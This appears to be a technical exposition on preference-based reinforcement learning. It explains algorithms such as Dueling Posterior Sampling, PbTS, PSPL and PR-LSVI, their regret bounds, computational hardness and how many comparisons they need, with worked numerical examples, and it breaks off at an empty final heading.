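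Feedback during an episode can make learning exponentially easier, as Kausik and colleagues show with a combination lock that has H digits and A options for each. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, an agent can find the combination one digit at a time. With four digits, ten options and reliable clicks, that takes at most 40 attempts. If the only feedback comes at the end, the agent may have to try all 10,000 combinations, and if that feedback is noisy, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(A^H·T). The ordinary reward-based algorithm GOLF can use the clicks if it treats the whole history as the state. The dimension in its regret bound is then A, whereas the standard Bellman eluder dimension grows as A^H.

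## How does posterior sampling learn from comparisons?

LPbRL and PbOP search for the most uncertain pair of policies, which is usually intractable. Posterior sampling, an idea William Thompson proposed in 1933, replaces this search with random sampling. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible transitions and rewards, and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. To choose a policy, it draws one model from the posterior and computes the best policy for that model, which is an ordinary planning problem.

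The learner therefore picks each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. It tries many policies while the posterior is wide, because the draws vary, and explores less as the posterior narrows and the draws agree more often.

### Regret averaged over a prior

Bayesian regret is the expected value of Reg(T) when the environment and the judge's rewards are drawn from the learner's prior. The expectation also averages over the random transitions, the judge's answers and the learner's own draws.

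A learner with low Bayesian regret can still have high regret in a particular environment. Suppose its expected regret is 100 in environments that make up 99% of the prior, and 50,000 in the remaining 1%. Its Bayesian regret is then only 599. If the Bayesian regret is B, an environment with prior probability p can have expected regret as high as B/p. Under a continuous prior, every environment has probability zero, so the bound does not limit the regret in any single one. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing an environment with expected regret above 10B is still at most 10%, but only if the learner's prior is correct.

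LPbRL's regret bound covers every environment in a class, so it also bounds the Bayesian regret for every prior on that class. A bound on Bayesian regret does not imply the same bound for every environment. Bayesian regret is easier to bound because, given the data, the drawn model and the true model have the same distribution. The value of the drawn policy in the drawn model therefore equals V⋆ on average, whereas an optimistic algorithm has to inflate its estimates to be sure of reaching V⋆.

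### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) combines two earlier algorithms, PSRL, which uses posterior sampling for reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, and Self-Sparring, which makes several draws from one posterior compete in a dueling bandit. In each round, DPS independently draws two models from its posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the judge which trajectory is better.

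For transitions, DPS keeps a Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. This is a distribution over lists of next-state probabilities, and updating it only requires adding the observed transitions to a table of counts. The rewards are harder because the judge never mentions single steps. DPS estimates them by Bayesian linear regression. Let x be the difference between the two trajectories' visit counts, and let y be 1/2 if the judge prefers the second trajectory and −1/2 otherwise. The estimated rewards are

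r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yx, with M = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

and DPS draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance b²M⁻¹. The factor b widens the distribution so that the proofs work.

Suppose a robot can stay or move in each of two rooms, a hall and a kitchen, and episodes last three steps. In one trajectory it stays in the hall throughout, and in the other it moves to the kitchen and stays there for two steps. The judge prefers the second. With λ = 1, every estimate starts at 0 with variance 1 (before multiplying by b²). Since the squares of x's entries add up to 14, the update gives r̂ = x/30 and M⁻¹ = I − xxᵀ/15.

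| State and action | Visits, hall trajectory | Visits, kitchen trajectory | x | Estimated reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 3 | 0 | −3 | −0.100 | 0.40 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen, stay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| Kitchen, move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

The regression divides the credit according to how much the visit counts differ. It reduces uncertainty about only one combination of rewards, the one along the direction of x, where the variance falls from 1 to 1/15. The variance in the other three directions remains 1.

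The algorithm also uses both trajectories to update its estimates of the transition probabilities. If the Dirichlet distributions start with one imaginary visit to each room, the estimated chance that moving from the hall leads to the kitchen rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The estimate for moving from the kitchen stays at 1/2 because the robot has not tried that move.

If b = 1, about 69% of reward draws now rank the kitchen trajectory higher. The two draws in a round rank the two trajectories differently 43% of the time. When they do, one policy may send the robot to the kitchen while the other keeps it in the hall, and the judge's next answer then gives direct evidence about which trajectory is better.

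The theory requires a larger b, about 3.3 in this example for a failure probability of 0.05. Novoseller and colleagues assume a linear link and scale the returns so that the link's slope is 1, so returns differ by at most 1/2 and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1/6. Yet the drawn reward for staying in the hall has a standard deviation of about 2, and only 56% of draws agree with the judge's answer. They found that such a wide distribution causes too much exploration and used a narrower one in their experiments.

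### Why the usual proof fails

Proofs for posterior sampling in linear bandits add up widths, as LPbRL's proof does, and rely on each play shrinking the width of the option played. This can fail in DPS, because DPS updates M with only the difference between the two trajectories. If both policies keep the robot in the hall, each trajectory has visit counts (3, 0, 0, 0), so their difference x is zero and M does not change. The width of those visit counts stays at √(9 × 0.40), or about 1.9. Each repeat of the pair adds another 1.9 to the sum, which therefore grows linearly. LPbRL avoids this by playing the candidate pair with the largest width, whereas DPS draws its pair at random.

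### The information ratio

Novoseller and colleagues instead compare regret directly with information, using a method that Russo and Van Roy developed for bandits. They first suppose that one policy in each round comes from a fixed distribution, and count only the regret of the other policy. The information ratio for a round is

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about which policy is best).

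Information here means the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log K when K candidates are equally likely. If Γ never exceeds G, a round that gains information I has expected regret at most √(G·I). The total gain over all rounds can't exceed the initial entropy E, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the regret of that one policy over T rounds is at most √(G·E·T).

There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, so E is at most SH log A. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, E is at most 34.7. Novoseller and colleagues derive a limit of SA/2 for Γ, which is 10 here. A round with expected regret 0.1 then yields at least 0.1²/10 = 0.001 units of information, so at most about 34,700 such rounds can occur.

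To derive the limit SA/2, let pⱼ be the posterior probability that policy πⱼ is best. Consider a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is

√(pⱼpₖ) × (the change in πⱼ's expected win rate on learning that πₖ is best).

The diagonal entries sum to the expected regret because posterior sampling plays πⱼ with probability pⱼ. The information gain is at least twice the sum of the squared entries, by Pinsker's inequality. For any matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank times the sum of the squared entries. Under the linear link, win rates are linear in the SA unknown rewards, so the rank is at most SA and Γ is at most SA/2.

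This argument needs known transitions, so that learning that πₖ is best changes only the learner's beliefs about rewards. If the transitions are unknown, it also changes the learner's beliefs about where πⱼ leads, and the expected win rate no longer splits into a reward part and a visit-count part. Novoseller and colleagues therefore show that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true transitions. If DPS stopped visiting some reachable state-action pair, the reward there would stay uncertain, and DPS would eventually sample a reward high enough to send the agent back. In the limit, Γ is again at most SA/2.

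They also prove that each policy's chance of being optimal approaches 1, so both distributions settle down and the argument for one policy applies to each. Adding the two bounds gives the asymptotic rate

S√(2AT log A),

where T counts time steps. Each of the two bounds counts the steps of a single policy, so over T rounds the rate is S√(2AHT log A), or about 37√T in the case with 10 states.

The result is asymptotic because the proof puts no limit on how long the transitions take to settle. The regret before that point is a constant of unknown size, so it could dominate for any number of rounds. With known transitions, the bound on Γ holds from the start. The other policy's distribution can change between rounds, because past data determine it in each round.

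Even then, the matrix argument does not fully apply to DPS, because it assumes draws from the exact posterior. DPS draws rewards from a normal distribution widened by b, although the judge's binary answers do not have normal noise. The chance that DPS plays a policy is therefore not exactly the probability that the policy is best.

The proof uses the linear link to make the difference in expected answers equal the difference in return and to keep the rank of the matrix at SA. Neither property holds exactly for a logistic judge. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that a 2018 analysis of the information ratio for other links, including the logistic one, could help extend the result.

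The size of the regret also depends on how returns are scaled. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the linear link has slope 1/(2H), and regret in these units is 2H times larger. The rate then has the same order, up to logarithmic factors, as PSRL's bound for numerical rewards, which is HS√(AT) over T time steps. But PSRL's bound holds after any number of steps and includes the regret from learning the transitions.

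### Experiments with Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm. RiverSwim has six states in a row and two actions. Always choosing one action leads to a large, distant reward, while always choosing the other quickly leads to a small one. The second environment was a set of random decision processes with 10 states and 5 actions. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner observed the car's position and speed, each divided into ten intervals, and received a reward of −1 per step until the car reached the top or 500 steps had passed.

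The simulated judge followed a logistic link at four noise levels or a still noisier linear link. The baselines were EPMC, which also learns from preferences, and PSRL, which saw the true reward at every step. DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and came close to PSRL. It worked about equally well with three methods for dividing credit among steps. Two of these methods use Gaussian processes, which apply information about one state to similar states. These two often did best, although neither has a regret proof.

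In RiverSwim, most versions did better with a somewhat noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one. The authors attribute this to accurate preferences making it harder to leave the small reward. The comparison with EPMC somewhat favours DPS, since EPMC explores by taking random actions with a fixed probability and assumes that both trajectories start in the same state. The theorem doesn't cover most of these tests because it assumes a linear link.

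### A bound for any number of rounds

Wu and Sun prove a finite-time bound for Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), which uses the exact likelihood of the judge's answers under a known link function rather than a normal approximation. Suppose two reward functions start out equally likely. Under the first, a trajectory has a 73% chance of winning a comparison, and under the second it has a 50% chance. If the trajectory wins, the probability of the first function rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50), or 59%. The same rule updates the transition models, and the classes of reward functions and transition models can both be very general.

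In each round, PbTS draws a transition model Pₜ and a reward function rₜ, then computes the best policy πₜ for them. It pairs πₜ with the previous round's policy, πₜ₋₁, and queries the judge only if reward functions drawn from the posterior differ enough on the pair.

Let V(π; r, P) be the value of policy π under rewards r and transitions P, and let r⋆ and P⋆ be the true ones. Since the drawn model and the true model have the same distribution given the data, the expected shortfall of πₜ equals the average of

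V(πₜ; rₜ, Pₜ) − V(πₜ; r⋆, P⋆).

Wu and Sun split this into two parts:

- model regret: V(πₜ; rₜ, Pₜ) − V(πₜ; rₜ, P⋆)
- reward regret: [V(πₜ; rₜ, P⋆) − V(πₜ₋₁; rₜ, P⋆)] − [V(πₜ; r⋆, P⋆) − V(πₜ₋₁; r⋆, P⋆)].

The reward regret contains two extra terms for πₜ₋₁. They cancel on average because the learner chose πₜ₋₁ before drawing rₜ, and rₜ and r⋆ have the same distribution given the data. Comparisons can measure only differences between policies' values, and including these terms turns the error in one policy's value into an error in such a difference. For example, if rₜ gives every trajectory 10 points too many, the extra points cancel in the difference. The terms would also cancel if they used a policy from a second independent draw, as in DPS, but that would require solving another planning problem in each round.

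The rest of the proof uses the eluder dimension. With high probability, the true model predicts the past data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The drawn model must do so equally often, because it has the same distribution. Two such models can disagree strongly about new data only a limited number of times. If the judge answers in every round, the Bayesian regret is therefore of order

H²·D_P·√(T·L_P) + D_R·√(T·L_R)/α,

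up to logarithms. D_P and D_R are the eluder dimensions of the transition models and of the reward differences between two trajectories, in the version that adds up absolute differences. L_P and L_R are the logarithms of the bracketing numbers, which resemble covering numbers. As in LPbRL's bound, only the reward term depends on the link.

In the tabular case with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, D_P and D_R are about SA = 20, L_P is about S²A = 200, and L_R is about 20. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a linear link, α is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the transition term is about 7,100√T and the reward term about 890√T. DPS's asymptotic rate at this scale is only 370√T, but that excludes the regret from learning the transitions, which is part of the unknown constant.

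The bound is looser than necessary for simple reward classes. It grows linearly with D_R, while PbOP's bound grows as the square root of the corresponding dimension. For rewards linear in d features, the reward term is of order d^1.5·√T/α. This is larger than LPbRL's bound for known transitions by a factor of √d, even though LPbRL's bound holds in the worst case as well as on average.

PbTS also allows judges who score a whole trajectory, but then planning is hard again. Otherwise, the main computational obstacle is the posterior, which rarely has a simple formula for large model classes. Wu and Sun suggest approximating it by bootstrapping, in which the learner refits the model to randomly reweighted data and treats each fit as a draw from the posterior.

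### Starting from an imperfect judge's data

A learner often has comparisons before it starts to explore. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, use such data to build the starting distribution for posterior sampling. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is designed for low simple Bayesian regret, which counts only the shortfall of the final policy.

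The judge in the model is imperfect in two ways. Its reward weights differ from the true ones by normal noise with standard deviation s (the paper writes λ for 1/s), and its probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of β times the difference between its own scores for the two. A judge with β = 0 answers at random, while one with a large β and a large s gives consistent answers based on the wrong weights. PSPL takes β and s as known, so it can give less weight to a less competent judge's answers.

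PSPL first updates its prior with N offline comparisons. In each of K online rounds, it then makes two independent draws, as DPS does. After the last round, it returns the best policy for the most probable model. PSPL builds on Top-Two Thompson Sampling, whose name refers to the two candidates per round.

The paper's bound on simple Bayesian regret is of order √(δ₂·S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors. The term δ₂ bounds the probability that the offline data indicate a bad policy. It shrinks exponentially with N, at a speed that depends on the judge's error rate.

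But the printed bound can't be correct for all the judges it covers. An answer counts as an error only if it contradicts the judge's own weights, even when those weights are wrong. As s grows, the judge's weights become unrelated to the true rewards, yet the bound on the error rate falls towards 1/N. In the case with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, where returns can reach 5, the formula implies that 100 comparisons from such a judge and a single online round would keep the shortfall below about 0.003, with 85% confidence. A more general bound in the paper, which takes δ₂ as given, has a similar problem. It shrinks as 1/√K even for a judge with β = 0, whose answers carry no information about the rewards.

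The conversion from regret described earlier gives PbTS a guarantee on its final policy, but this guarantee does not account for any benefit from offline data.

The main evidence for PSPL is therefore experimental. The experiments use a bootstrapped version that perturbs the prior and randomly drops about 25% of the online comparisons and 40% of the offline ones before each fit. In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, PSPL had lower simple and cumulative regret than DPS and LPbRL. Its regret fell as N or β increased and as s decreased, and more data helped even when the judge was mediocre.

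Agnihotri and colleagues gave DPS the same 1,000 offline comparisons but gave LPbRL none, because it has no rule for using them. PSPL's results against DPS are therefore more informative than those against LPbRL, though PSPL also received the judge's competence as an input. The plots that vary N, β and s average only five runs, compared with 100 in the original DPS experiments.

The paper also applied PSPL to Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of generated images. Each trajectory was the sequence of steps by which an image generator turns noise into a picture. On the sample prompts in the paper, a reward model scored PSPL's images higher than DPS's. The test excluded LPbRL because its confidence sets grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

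## Which algorithms run in polynomial time?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. LPbRL and PbOP don't run in polynomial time, even in tabular problems. Wu and Sun designed Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), the first algorithm for trajectory comparisons with both polynomial running time and worst-case regret of order √T.

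### Why the most uncertain pair is hard to find

LPbRL looks for the two policies whose expected features are furthest apart. Dynamic programming can't find them, because it chooses the action in each state by considering only what can happen afterwards. Suppose a robot starts each episode in either the kitchen or the hall, with equal probability, and then turns left or right. The only feature is 1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, and the learner wants the policy furthest from one whose average feature is 0. Turning the same way in both rooms gives a distance of 1, while turning left in one and right in the other gives 0. The best turn in the hall therefore depends on the turn in the kitchen, although no episode visits both rooms.

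With one feature, the learner can treat the feature as a reward and solve two planning problems, one to maximise it and one to minimise it. With d features, it would have to do this for every weighting of the features, and the number of weightings to check grows exponentially with d.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) identified this obstacle for a learner that sees each episode's total reward. The search maximises a convex function over the average visit counts that policies can produce. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of them unless P = NP. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) makes the same argument for comparisons.

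A version of the robot example with many rooms shows where the hardness comes from. Each node of an arbitrary network becomes a room, and each link gets its own feature. A left turn adds 1 to the feature at one end of the link and subtracts 1 at the other, and a right turn does the opposite. The two contributions cancel if the robot turns the same way at both ends, and otherwise they add up to 2 or −2. Finding the policy with the longest feature vector therefore means splitting the rooms into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the NP-hard Max-Cut problem.

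LPbRL must also keep track of which policies remain. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, storing one bit for each of the 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies takes about 140 terabytes, and a sixth step multiplies this by 1,024. If the transitions are known and the features are additive, the learner can check whether a single policy remains without storing a list, because finding the other policy most likely to eliminate it is a convex minimisation problem. But the learner still has to find the most uncertain pair among the remaining policies.

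### Random noise instead of a search

PR-LSVI replaces the search over weightings with a random draw. It assumes a linear MDP in which the reward for a step is φ(s, a)·θ. The unknown vector θ has length at most B, and a trajectory's total feature vector has length at most 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit θ to the judge's past answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Add Gaussian noise with covariance σ²M⁻¹ to the fitted vector, where M = I + Σ xxᵀ and each x is the feature difference between two trajectories that the judge compared.
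3. Work backwards from the last step, estimating future values by least squares and adding noise to these estimates too.
4. Run the policy that always takes the action with the highest noisy estimate, and compare its trajectory with one from the previous round's policy.

The noise in step 2 changes the estimated return difference between two trajectories by a normally distributed amount. Its standard deviation is σ times the width of their feature difference, so the noise is large where the judge's answers have revealed little. The noisy reward is still an ordinary reward for each step, so dynamic programming can use it.

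A fixed bonus for each step would exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose a robot that picks up a parcel always delivers it later, and the judge has compared 100 trajectories containing both events with 100 containing neither. The learner knows the total reward for the two events well, but not how it divides between them. With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 for each event but only 0.10 for their sum, because the two errors have correlation −0.99. Separate bonuses of one standard deviation would total 1.42. The correct bonus depends on the whole trajectory. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain that such a bonus makes efficient planning impossible.

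Because the environment is a linear MDP, step 3 has to estimate only d weights per time step. PR-LSVI estimates them by regressing the estimated values of observed next states on the features of the preceding state and action. The covariance of the noise it adds depends on how often the learner has tried each feature direction at that time step.

These regressions can produce values that are far too high for unfamiliar actions. PR-LSVI therefore replaces the estimated future value with H − h, the highest possible return after step h, when the width of φ(s, a) exceeds a cutoff. For widths between half the cutoff and the cutoff, it blends the two values. Clipping every estimate to the possible range would bias the noise, because whether the clip applies depends on the noise. The width depends only on past data, so using it to decide when to replace an estimate avoids this bias.

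### Why the previous policy is the opponent

Randomisation gives low regret if the learner is optimistic often enough. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Wu and Sun define optimism relative to the opponent. A round is optimistic if the current policy's estimated advantage over the opponent is at least as large as the best policy's true advantage over it.

Suppose first that the transitions are known, and let u be the width between the best policy and the opponent. The error in the best policy's advantage under the fitted rewards is at most σu. The noise in this advantage is normal with standard deviation σu, so it has about a 16% chance of being at least σu and offsetting the error. The current policy has the highest noisy value, so its estimated advantage is then at least as large as the best policy's true advantage. When the transitions must also be estimated, the noise in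 the value estimates has an independent 16% chance of offsetting the transition errors. A round is therefore optimistic with probability at least 0.16², or about 2.5%.

This calculation requires the learner to fix the opponent before drawing the noise. Otherwise the noise influences both policies, and its effect on the difference may no longer be normally distributed. In the extreme case, the opponent is the current policy, whose estimated advantage with known transitions is always zero, so the round is never optimistic unless the policy is already the best. The previous greedy policy is independent of the new noise and, unlike a fixed reference policy, improves over time.

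One optimistic round in 40 is enough for √T regret, but the bound then includes a factor of about 40. Cassel and colleagues avoid this factor in their setting, where the learner sees the summed reward of each episode. They draw several noise vectors per episode and follow the policy with the highest estimated value. If each draw had a 16% chance of being optimistic, the chance that none of 80 draws was optimistic would be less than one in a million.

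### The regret bound

If the learner queries the judge often enough, PR-LSVI's regret is with high probability of order

d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

up to logarithms, where γ = √(1/α + B²). Take d = H = 10 and γ = 1, ignoring constants. This choice of γ is generous, because 1/α is at least 2 for the linear link and at least 4 for the logistic one.

The leading term is about 316,000√T. The noisy reward vector can be off by about dγ = 10 per step, so the estimated values can reach about 100, although no true return exceeds 10. Regression errors for values of this size are of order 1,000. The noise must be larger by a factor of √H to offset errors at all steps, and a random vector in d dimensions is longer by another factor of √d, which gives about 10,000. The widths add up to about H√(dT), or 31.6√T, and multiplying this by 10,000 gives the leading term.

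The additive term comes from the cutoff, which is 1/(d^(5/2)H^(3/2)γ), or 1/10,000. The learner can visit state-action pairs above this cutoff about dH × 10,000² = 10¹⁰ times, and the proof allows an error of about 10,000 for each visit, for a total of 10¹⁴.

Regret can never exceed 2HT, which is 20T here, so the bound improves on this limit only after about 5 × 10¹² rounds. A judge who answered once per second would need about 160,000 years to make that many comparisons. The √T term exceeds the other term only after 10¹⁷ rounds.

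The theorem shows that an algorithm can learn from comparisons in a linear MDP with both √T regret and polynomial running time. It doesn't usefully predict how quickly PR-LSVI learns, and Wu and Sun report no experiments. Part of the additive term is clearly an artefact of the proof, because a round can't add more than 20 to the regret, however large the error in the estimates. But the cutoff is part of the algorithm. After t rounds, the width of a unit feature vector is at least about 1/√t, so it stays above 1/10,000 for the first 100 million rounds. Until then, PR-LSVI gives every action with a unit feature vector the same future value and chooses between them only by the noisy reward for the current step. A higher cutoff might work much better in practice, but the theorem would not cover it.

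Polynomial-time algorithms can also be slow. In every round, PR-LSVI recomputes the values of all the next states it has used so far. Over T rounds, a direct implementation of this recomputation takes about HAd²T²/2 operations. With two actions, a million rounds take 10¹⁵ operations, or about 17 minutes at 10¹² operations per second. At the same speed, 5 × 10¹² rounds would take about 800 million years.

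### Computational demands compared

| Algorithm | Learning from the data | Choosing policies | Polynomial time? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | Non-convex fit | Search over pairs of surviving policies | Not in general | √T regret |
| PbOP | Confidence sets for general function classes | Search over pairs of surviving policies | Not in general | √T preference regret |
| DPS | Linear regression and transition counts | Two planning problems | Yes, tabular | Asymptotic Bayesian regret |
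| PbTS | Draws from the exact posterior | One planning problem | Only if sampling is fast | √T Bayesian regret |
| PEPS | Dueling bandit at each state | Planning to reach each state | Yes, tabular | Good final policy |
| P2R with UCBVI-BF | Set of candidate rewards | Planning by UCBVI-BF | Yes, tabular | Good final policy |
| PR-LSVI | Concave maximum likelihood (logistic link) and least squares | One pass of noisy value iteration | Yes, linear MDPs | √T regret |

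The planning entries assume that the return is a sum of rewards over steps. For other link functions, PR-LSVI's maximum-likelihood problem may not be concave, in which case its running-time guarantee needs a separate argument.

In some tabular problems, PbTS takes less computation than the table suggests. With a logistic judge and a normal prior on the rewards, the reward posterior is log-concave, so standard methods can approximately sample from it in polynomial time.

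Random sampling usually weakens the statistical guarantee. In the tabular setting with summed rewards and known transitions, Efroni and colleagues prove regret over T episodes of order SAH√T for an intractable optimistic algorithm and (SA)^(3/2)H√T for a tractable sampling algorithm. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, these bounds are 100√T and 447√T. The sampling algorithm needs only about 9,400 operations per episode, ignoring constants.

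### Faster and tighter methods

Learning from comparisons does not require PR-LSVI's factor of d³, since RTPQ's regret in linear MDPs grows only linearly with d. The large additive term may be avoidable too, although the evidence comes from a theorem for summed rewards that does not cover comparisons. In that setting, Cassel and colleagues replace the cutoff with a loose clip that is symmetric around zero, and their regret bound of order √(d⁵H⁷T) has no separate additive term. With d = H = 10, this bound falls below the trivial limit after about 10¹⁰ episodes.

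Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do treat comparisons, and their Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO) needs no cutoff. It adds noise to the fitted rewards, then has an ordinary reward-based algorithm find a nearly optimal policy for them. Its regret is of order √(d³T/α), so the dependence on d falls from d³ to d^1.5, or from 1,000 to 32 for d = 10. (The paper halves the regret and discounts future rewards.)

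However, RPO's bound leaves out any episodes that the reward-based algorithm uses to learn the transitions. In each round, that algorithm must find a policy within 1/√T of the best for the noisy rewards. With 10,000 rounds in the same tabular case, UCBVI-BF would need about 25 million episodes per round by its own bound, or 250 billion in total if it started afresh each time, while RPO's regret counts only 20,000 episodes. The omission doesn't matter if the transitions are known or a simulator is available.

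Pavlovic and colleagues extend randomised exploration to kernel-based environments, which can have infinitely many features. Each round, their algorithm, PROSTO, draws noise twice independently and plays the greedy policy for each draw. It runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds, but its regret grows faster than √T because the class of possible value functions becomes more complex as data accumulate. For a kernel whose j-th most important feature has weight proportional to 1/j³, regret grows as T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether the best possible rate is achievable.

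In October 2026, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for linear MDPs whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm works even if the learner sees only the sum of the rewards in each episode, but it still needs that sum as a number.

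## How many comparisons does low regret require?

PR-LSVI and PbTS have regret of order √T if the judge answers in every round, but Wu and Sun designed both to skip comparisons that would provide little information. Skipped rounds still add to regret, so these algorithms need separate bounds on regret and on queries.

Skipping comparisons matters most in a fast simulator. A judge who takes 30 seconds per comparison would need about 8,300 hours to compare every pair in a million rounds. If each round takes a real robot two hours, the extra 30 seconds hardly matter, so there is little reason to skip comparisons.

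### The query rule

After running both policies, the learner checks how much it still doesn't know about the difference between the two returns. It imagines drawing two reward functions, r and r′, from its current distribution over rewards. It asks the judge only if

E|[r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r′(τ) − r′(τ′)]| > ε,

where the average is over the two draws. For PbTS, the distribution is the posterior. For PR-LSVI, it is the normal distribution around the fitted rewards that also supplies the exploration noise. The learner can estimate the average by sampling. Many older methods instead look for the largest disagreement between any two reward functions that fit the data, which is often intractable.

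PR-LSVI can decide when to ask for a comparison without sampling. If u is the width of the feature difference between the trajectories, the two draws differ by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation √2·σu. The average size of this difference is 2σu/√π, or about 1.13σu. The learner asks when this average exceeds ε, which happens when u exceeds about 0.89ε/σ.

In the earlier parcel example, the width is 0.10 if one trajectory contains both a pick-up and a delivery and the other contains neither. For σ = 1, the average disagreement is then 0.11. If the robot instead loses the parcel after picking it up, the width is 0.71 and the average disagreement is 0.80. With ε = 0.2, the learner queries only the second pair.

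### What unasked rounds add to regret

When the learner skips a comparison, it still observes the transitions, so only errors in the rewards go uncorrected. In PR-LSVI, the fitting error and the added noise together change the estimated return difference by at most about σ√d times the width, up to logarithmic factors. The width in a round without a comparison is at most 0.89ε/σ, so these errors add at most order ε√d to the regret per round, or ε√d·T over T rounds.

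For PbTS, Wu and Sun state a smaller total of order εT, but their rule doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each episode is a single choice among 100 actions. One action returns 1, the others return 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. For any two actions, most reward functions drawn from the posterior assign 0 to both, so the average disagreement is below 0.04. With ε = 0.05, PbTS therefore never requests a comparison and its posterior never changes. It keeps picking actions at random, with an expected regret of 1.98 per round. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the drawn reward function also determines which action the learner plays.

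A small change to the rule fixes this: the learner should compare the reward function it used for planning with other draws, instead of comparing two fresh draws. In the example, that function gives the chosen action a return of 1, while nearly every other draw gives it 0, so the disagreement is about 1 and the learner requests a comparison. Under this rule, reward errors in a round without a comparison add at most ε to each policy's expected regret, and the proof bounding the number of queries still holds.

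### Why the learner eventually stops asking

Each answer shrinks the width in the direction of the pair that the judge compared. By the determinant argument used for LPbRL, the squared widths in the asked rounds, each capped at 1, add up to at most 2d log(1 + 4T). Each asked round contributes at least 0.785ε²/σ² to this sum when ε is small, so PR-LSVI makes at most

2.55·σ²d·log(1 + 4T)/ε²

comparisons. With d = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39,000 in a million rounds.

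The theory sets σ to about γ√d, where γ = √(1/α + B²) as before, so the number of comparisons is of order d²γ²/ε². Wu and Sun's published bound is d⁴γ⁴/ε² because their proof replaces the threshold with a much lower one. The exact formula for the disagreement makes this replacement unnecessary.

The threshold ε can be fairly high without affecting PR-LSVI's overall regret bound, whose main term is d³H^(5/2)γ√T. If ε is (dH)^(5/2)γ/√T, the rounds without a comparison add no more than this term, and the learner requests a comparison in only about one round in d³H⁵. For d = H = 10, that is one in 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fraction is this small mainly because the bound on errors from learning the transitions is very loose.

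For PbTS, an asked round is a surprising round in the sense of the eluder dimension, since some two plausible reward functions disagree by more than ε/2. The expected number of queries is therefore of order

min{D₂·L_R/(α²ε²), D_R·√(T·L_R)/(αε)}.

D_R is the eluder dimension defined with sums of absolute differences, as in the regret bound for PbTS, and D₂ is the usual version, defined with sums of squares. In the tabular case with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the first expression is about 40,000/ε². Ignoring constants, the second is smaller than both the first and T only if D₂ exceeds D_R². Wu and Sun leave open whether on the order of D_R/ε² comparisons are enough.

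### The trade-off

Suppose the learner sets ε = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2. Looking only at the dependence on T, regret is then of order T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons of order T^(2β). For a million rounds, ignoring all other factors:

| β | Threshold ε | Regret | Comparisons | Judge's time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 1/3 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 83 hours |
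| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 (every round) | 8,300 hours |

If one comparison counts as much as one unit of regret, the middle row has the lowest total, 20,000. The sum of T^(1−β) and T^(2β) grows most slowly with T at β = 1/3, where both terms are T^(2/3). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* cites a 2023 result by Tucker and colleagues with the same rate for bandits with a penalty for each reward observation.

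The first two rows don't require a clever query rule. If the learner explores first, as described earlier, and Q comparisons leave a final error of about 1/√Q, its regret is about Q + T/√Q, which is 32,600 for Q = 1,000 and 20,000 for Q = 10,000. With more than T^(2/3) comparisons, the initial phase adds too much regret, and the learner has to play good policies while it is still requesting comparisons.

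Several recent results show that a final error of order 1/√Q is achievable in one-step problems after Q comparisons. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025), a neural network's worst shortfall in any context shrinks as √(d̃/Q), where d̃ is an effective number of features. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also proves a 1/√Q rate. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), Kayal, Vakili and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(Γ·Q) for rewards defined by a kernel, where Γ measures the kernel's complexity. For common kernels, finding a good option takes about as many comparisons as it would numerical observations.

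### Why no algorithm can avoid the trade-off

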